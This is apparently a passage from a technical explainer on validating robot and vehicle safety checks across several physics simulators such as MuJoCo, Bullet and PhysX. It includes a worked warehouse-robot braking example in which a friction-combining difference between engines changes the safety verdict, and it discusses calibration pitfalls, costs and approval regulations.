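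Next, the engineer reduces the scenario to the moment when the engines diverge. The engineer records the control commands from one engine and applies them in the other, so that the controller can't react to small differences and enlarge them, then finds the first step at which the gap exceeds the engines' own variation. After that, the engineer removes objects one by one, leaving each one out if the engines still disagree without it. Random variation can make an irrelevant object seem necessary for the disagreement. If the engines disagree in 70% of runs, there is a 30% chance that they will agree in a single run after such an object is removed. The chance that they will agree in three runs out of three is about 3%.

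The last step is to measure the reduced situation in the real world. By then it may be as simple as one wheel sliding on one floor, which is much easier to measure than a complete driving scenario.

| Finding | Likely cause | What happens to the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts change between repeats in one engine | Random variation | Estimate the failure rate and compare it with the permitted rate |
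| The gap closes after correcting the scene or timing | Translation error | Rerun the candidate in both engines |
| The gap depends on the time step or contact settings | Different approximations | Keep the rejection until a measurement settles the matter |
| One engine breaks its own rules or a law of physics | Bug | Repair or replace the engine, then rerun every scenario |

Even if a bug explains the rejection, the candidate may still be dangerous.

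### Engines compared with real impacts

Measurements are also necessary where engines agree, because comparing engines only with each other can't reveal an error they share. In 2015, Erez, Tassa and Todorov ran the same models in Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX for *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*. According to Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's summary, MuJoCo was the fastest and most accurate on robotics tasks, while ODE was fastest on a task with 27 loose capsules, which resembles a computer game more than a robot.

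Todorov had led the development of MuJoCo, which is a reason for some caution. The accuracy measure also tested only whether an engine was consistent with itself, so an engine with the wrong friction could still score well.

In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) compared Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet with recordings of real objects, after using the recordings to find suitable contact parameters for each engine. The engines reproduced a cube's landing on a table surprisingly well when it didn't bounce much, but they generally failed to reproduce bounces. They also captured well the overall motion of Cassie, a two-legged robot, as it landed from a jump, but differences between the real robot and its simulated model limited the accuracy.

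The bouncing cube suggests how the unanimity rule could fail. If a dropped tool could bounce off a table into someone's lap, all three engines might make it land too softly and pass the candidate. A checker who investigated only disagreements would miss this case.

The shared weakness may come from the methods themselves. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* cites a 2023 comparison of contact models by Le Lidec and colleagues as evidence that keeping the calculations manageable makes these models somewhat less physically consistent.

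Real measurements vary as well. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) explains that an impact makes a robot vibrate, and that surfaces meant to touch at the same moment may touch at slightly different ones, which makes the response unpredictable at each repetition. One real trial therefore can't show which engine is right. For slower arm movements, *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (Collins, Howard and Leitner, 2018) compared several simulators with motion capture of a real arm. A checker could use motion capture for the few situations that a diagnosis has singled out, and for a random sample of those in which the engines agree.

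### A robot that stops too late

In this invented example, a warehouse robot drives at 4 m/s and has to stop within 1.3 m if a person steps in front of it. The robot passes in MuJoCo, where it stops after 1.02 m, but fails in Bullet, where it needs 1.70 m.

Repeated runs in each engine differ by less than 1 cm, so random variation can't explain the 68 cm gap between engines. The robot's mass, speed and the moment its wheels lock all match. Both scene files set the friction coefficient to 0.8 for the wheels and 0.6 for the floor.

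The engineer then logs the friction that each engine applies where the wheels touch the floor. MuJoCo uses 0.8 and Bullet uses 0.48. Engines need a rule for combining the values of two materials, and their default rules differ. With locked wheels, the stopping distance is

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The table includes PhysX for comparison:

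| Engine | Default rule | Friction applied | Stopping distance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | Larger value | 0.80 | 1.02 m | Safe |
| PhysX | Average | 0.70 | 1.17 m | Safe |
| Bullet | Product | 0.48 | 1.70 m | Unsafe |

To test this explanation, the engineer sets the friction at the contact to 0.6 in both MuJoCo and Bullet, and the robot stops after about 1.36 m in each. The disagreement came from a translation error, because different engines compute different contact friction from the same two numbers in a scene file. The test doesn't show what the real friction is, since 0.6 was only a convenient value.

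In twenty braking trials on the warehouse floor, the robot's stopping distance averaged 1.48 m and reached a maximum of 1.55 m, which correspond to friction coefficients of 0.55 and 0.53. The robot is therefore unsafe. Bullet's verdict was correct, although the stopping distance it computed was wrong. A majority vote among the three engines would have accepted the robot.

The checker withdraws MuJoCo's pass and records the measured friction in both scenes. The developer then lowers the top speed to 3.5 m/s. With a friction coefficient of 0.53, the robot should stop in about 1.18 m. The slower version counts as a new candidate and must be tested again in both engines, then in a few real stops at the new speed. The result applies only to the floor used in the trials, and a wet floor would need its own measurements.

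### Tuning engines until they agree

An engineer in a hurry could have ended the warehouse disagreement in a minute by raising Bullet's friction to 0.8, but both engines would then have wrongly passed the robot. Adjusting friction to match the other engine's output, instead of calibrating it against braking trials, loses the benefit of using different engines.

Suppose two engines each falsely pass 10% of unsafe candidates, independently of each other. Both engines then pass 1% of unsafe candidates. Now suppose tuning makes the second engine copy the first one's result on a random half of unsafe candidates, while its errors on the rest remain independent. Its total error rate stays at 10%, but both engines now pass 5.5% of unsafe candidates, and disagreements on unsafe candidates fall from 18% to 9%. A manager who judges the cross-check by how often the engines agree would see an improvement,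 although unsafe candidates now pass both engines more than five times as often.

This can happen gradually if engineers investigate only disagreements and stop as soon as the engines match.

Changing what a check measures can also hide a disagreement between simulators. Borg and colleagues recommend that searches for dangerous scenarios use measurements that depend little on a simulator's internals, and they expect more consistent results without the sensor's time to collision. This is sensible for a search that should work in any simulator. In a safety check, however, leaving out that measurement could hide the problem, because the sensor helps determine whether the driver gets a warning.

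To reduce the risk, an engineer should change an engine's setting only because of a measurement, a documented error or a mistake in the scene, and should write down the reason. Keeping some measurements out of the calibration also helps. For example, if the engineer sets the friction from braking trials at 2 m/s, trials at 4 m/s can show whether the engine predicts results it wasn't adjusted to fit. The engineer should also calibrate each engine separately, as in the experiments by Acosta and colleagues, though a faulty speed sensor would still cause errors in every calibration.

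### What a second engine costs, and what approval rules require

Moving a test to another simulator takes skilled work even when the scene is simple. Borg and colleagues had help from the original test's lead developer, who worked with them during a two-month research visit. They reused PeVi unchanged, and most of the differences were in how it connected to the simulator. The vendors had licensed the two simulators to different organisations, so the team had to run them on separate computers.

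The extra computing time depends on the second engine. In the SimFusion experiments, adding the simple simulator to every detailed run would have taken about 25% more time for FrenetiX and 54% more for emergency braking. Repeats can add more time than the second engine. CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* averaged about 13 minutes each. At that rate, 200 scenarios with ten repeats would take 18 days on one computer, and a second engine of the same speed would double that.

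Some of the repeats may be unnecessary. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test's results would vary. Their F1 scores, which reach 100% only when there are no missed cases or false alerts, were between 82% and 96% in three setups. A checker could use these predictions to choose which tests to repeat most, but should still repeat scenarios that come close to a safety limit, because a test wrongly predicted to be consistent could have passed by chance.

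Vehicle approval rules already address the credibility of simulation. ISO/PAS 21448 is an early version of an international standard on hazards that can arise even when no component has broken. It treats simulation as one of the main ways to check self-driving cars. Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators for such checks and planned to develop advice for the part of the standard on simulating selected scenarios.

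The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles, requires a manufacturer that relies on simulation to show that the simulation is credible. The evidence includes checks of the software, an analysis of how strongly the results depend on the inputs, and validation against real data. A good diagnosis of why engines disagree involves many of the same steps, and validation against real data can catch errors that several engines share. But a manufacturer can meet the requirements with a single simulator, so an approval doesn't show that anyone has tried the same scenarios in a second engine.
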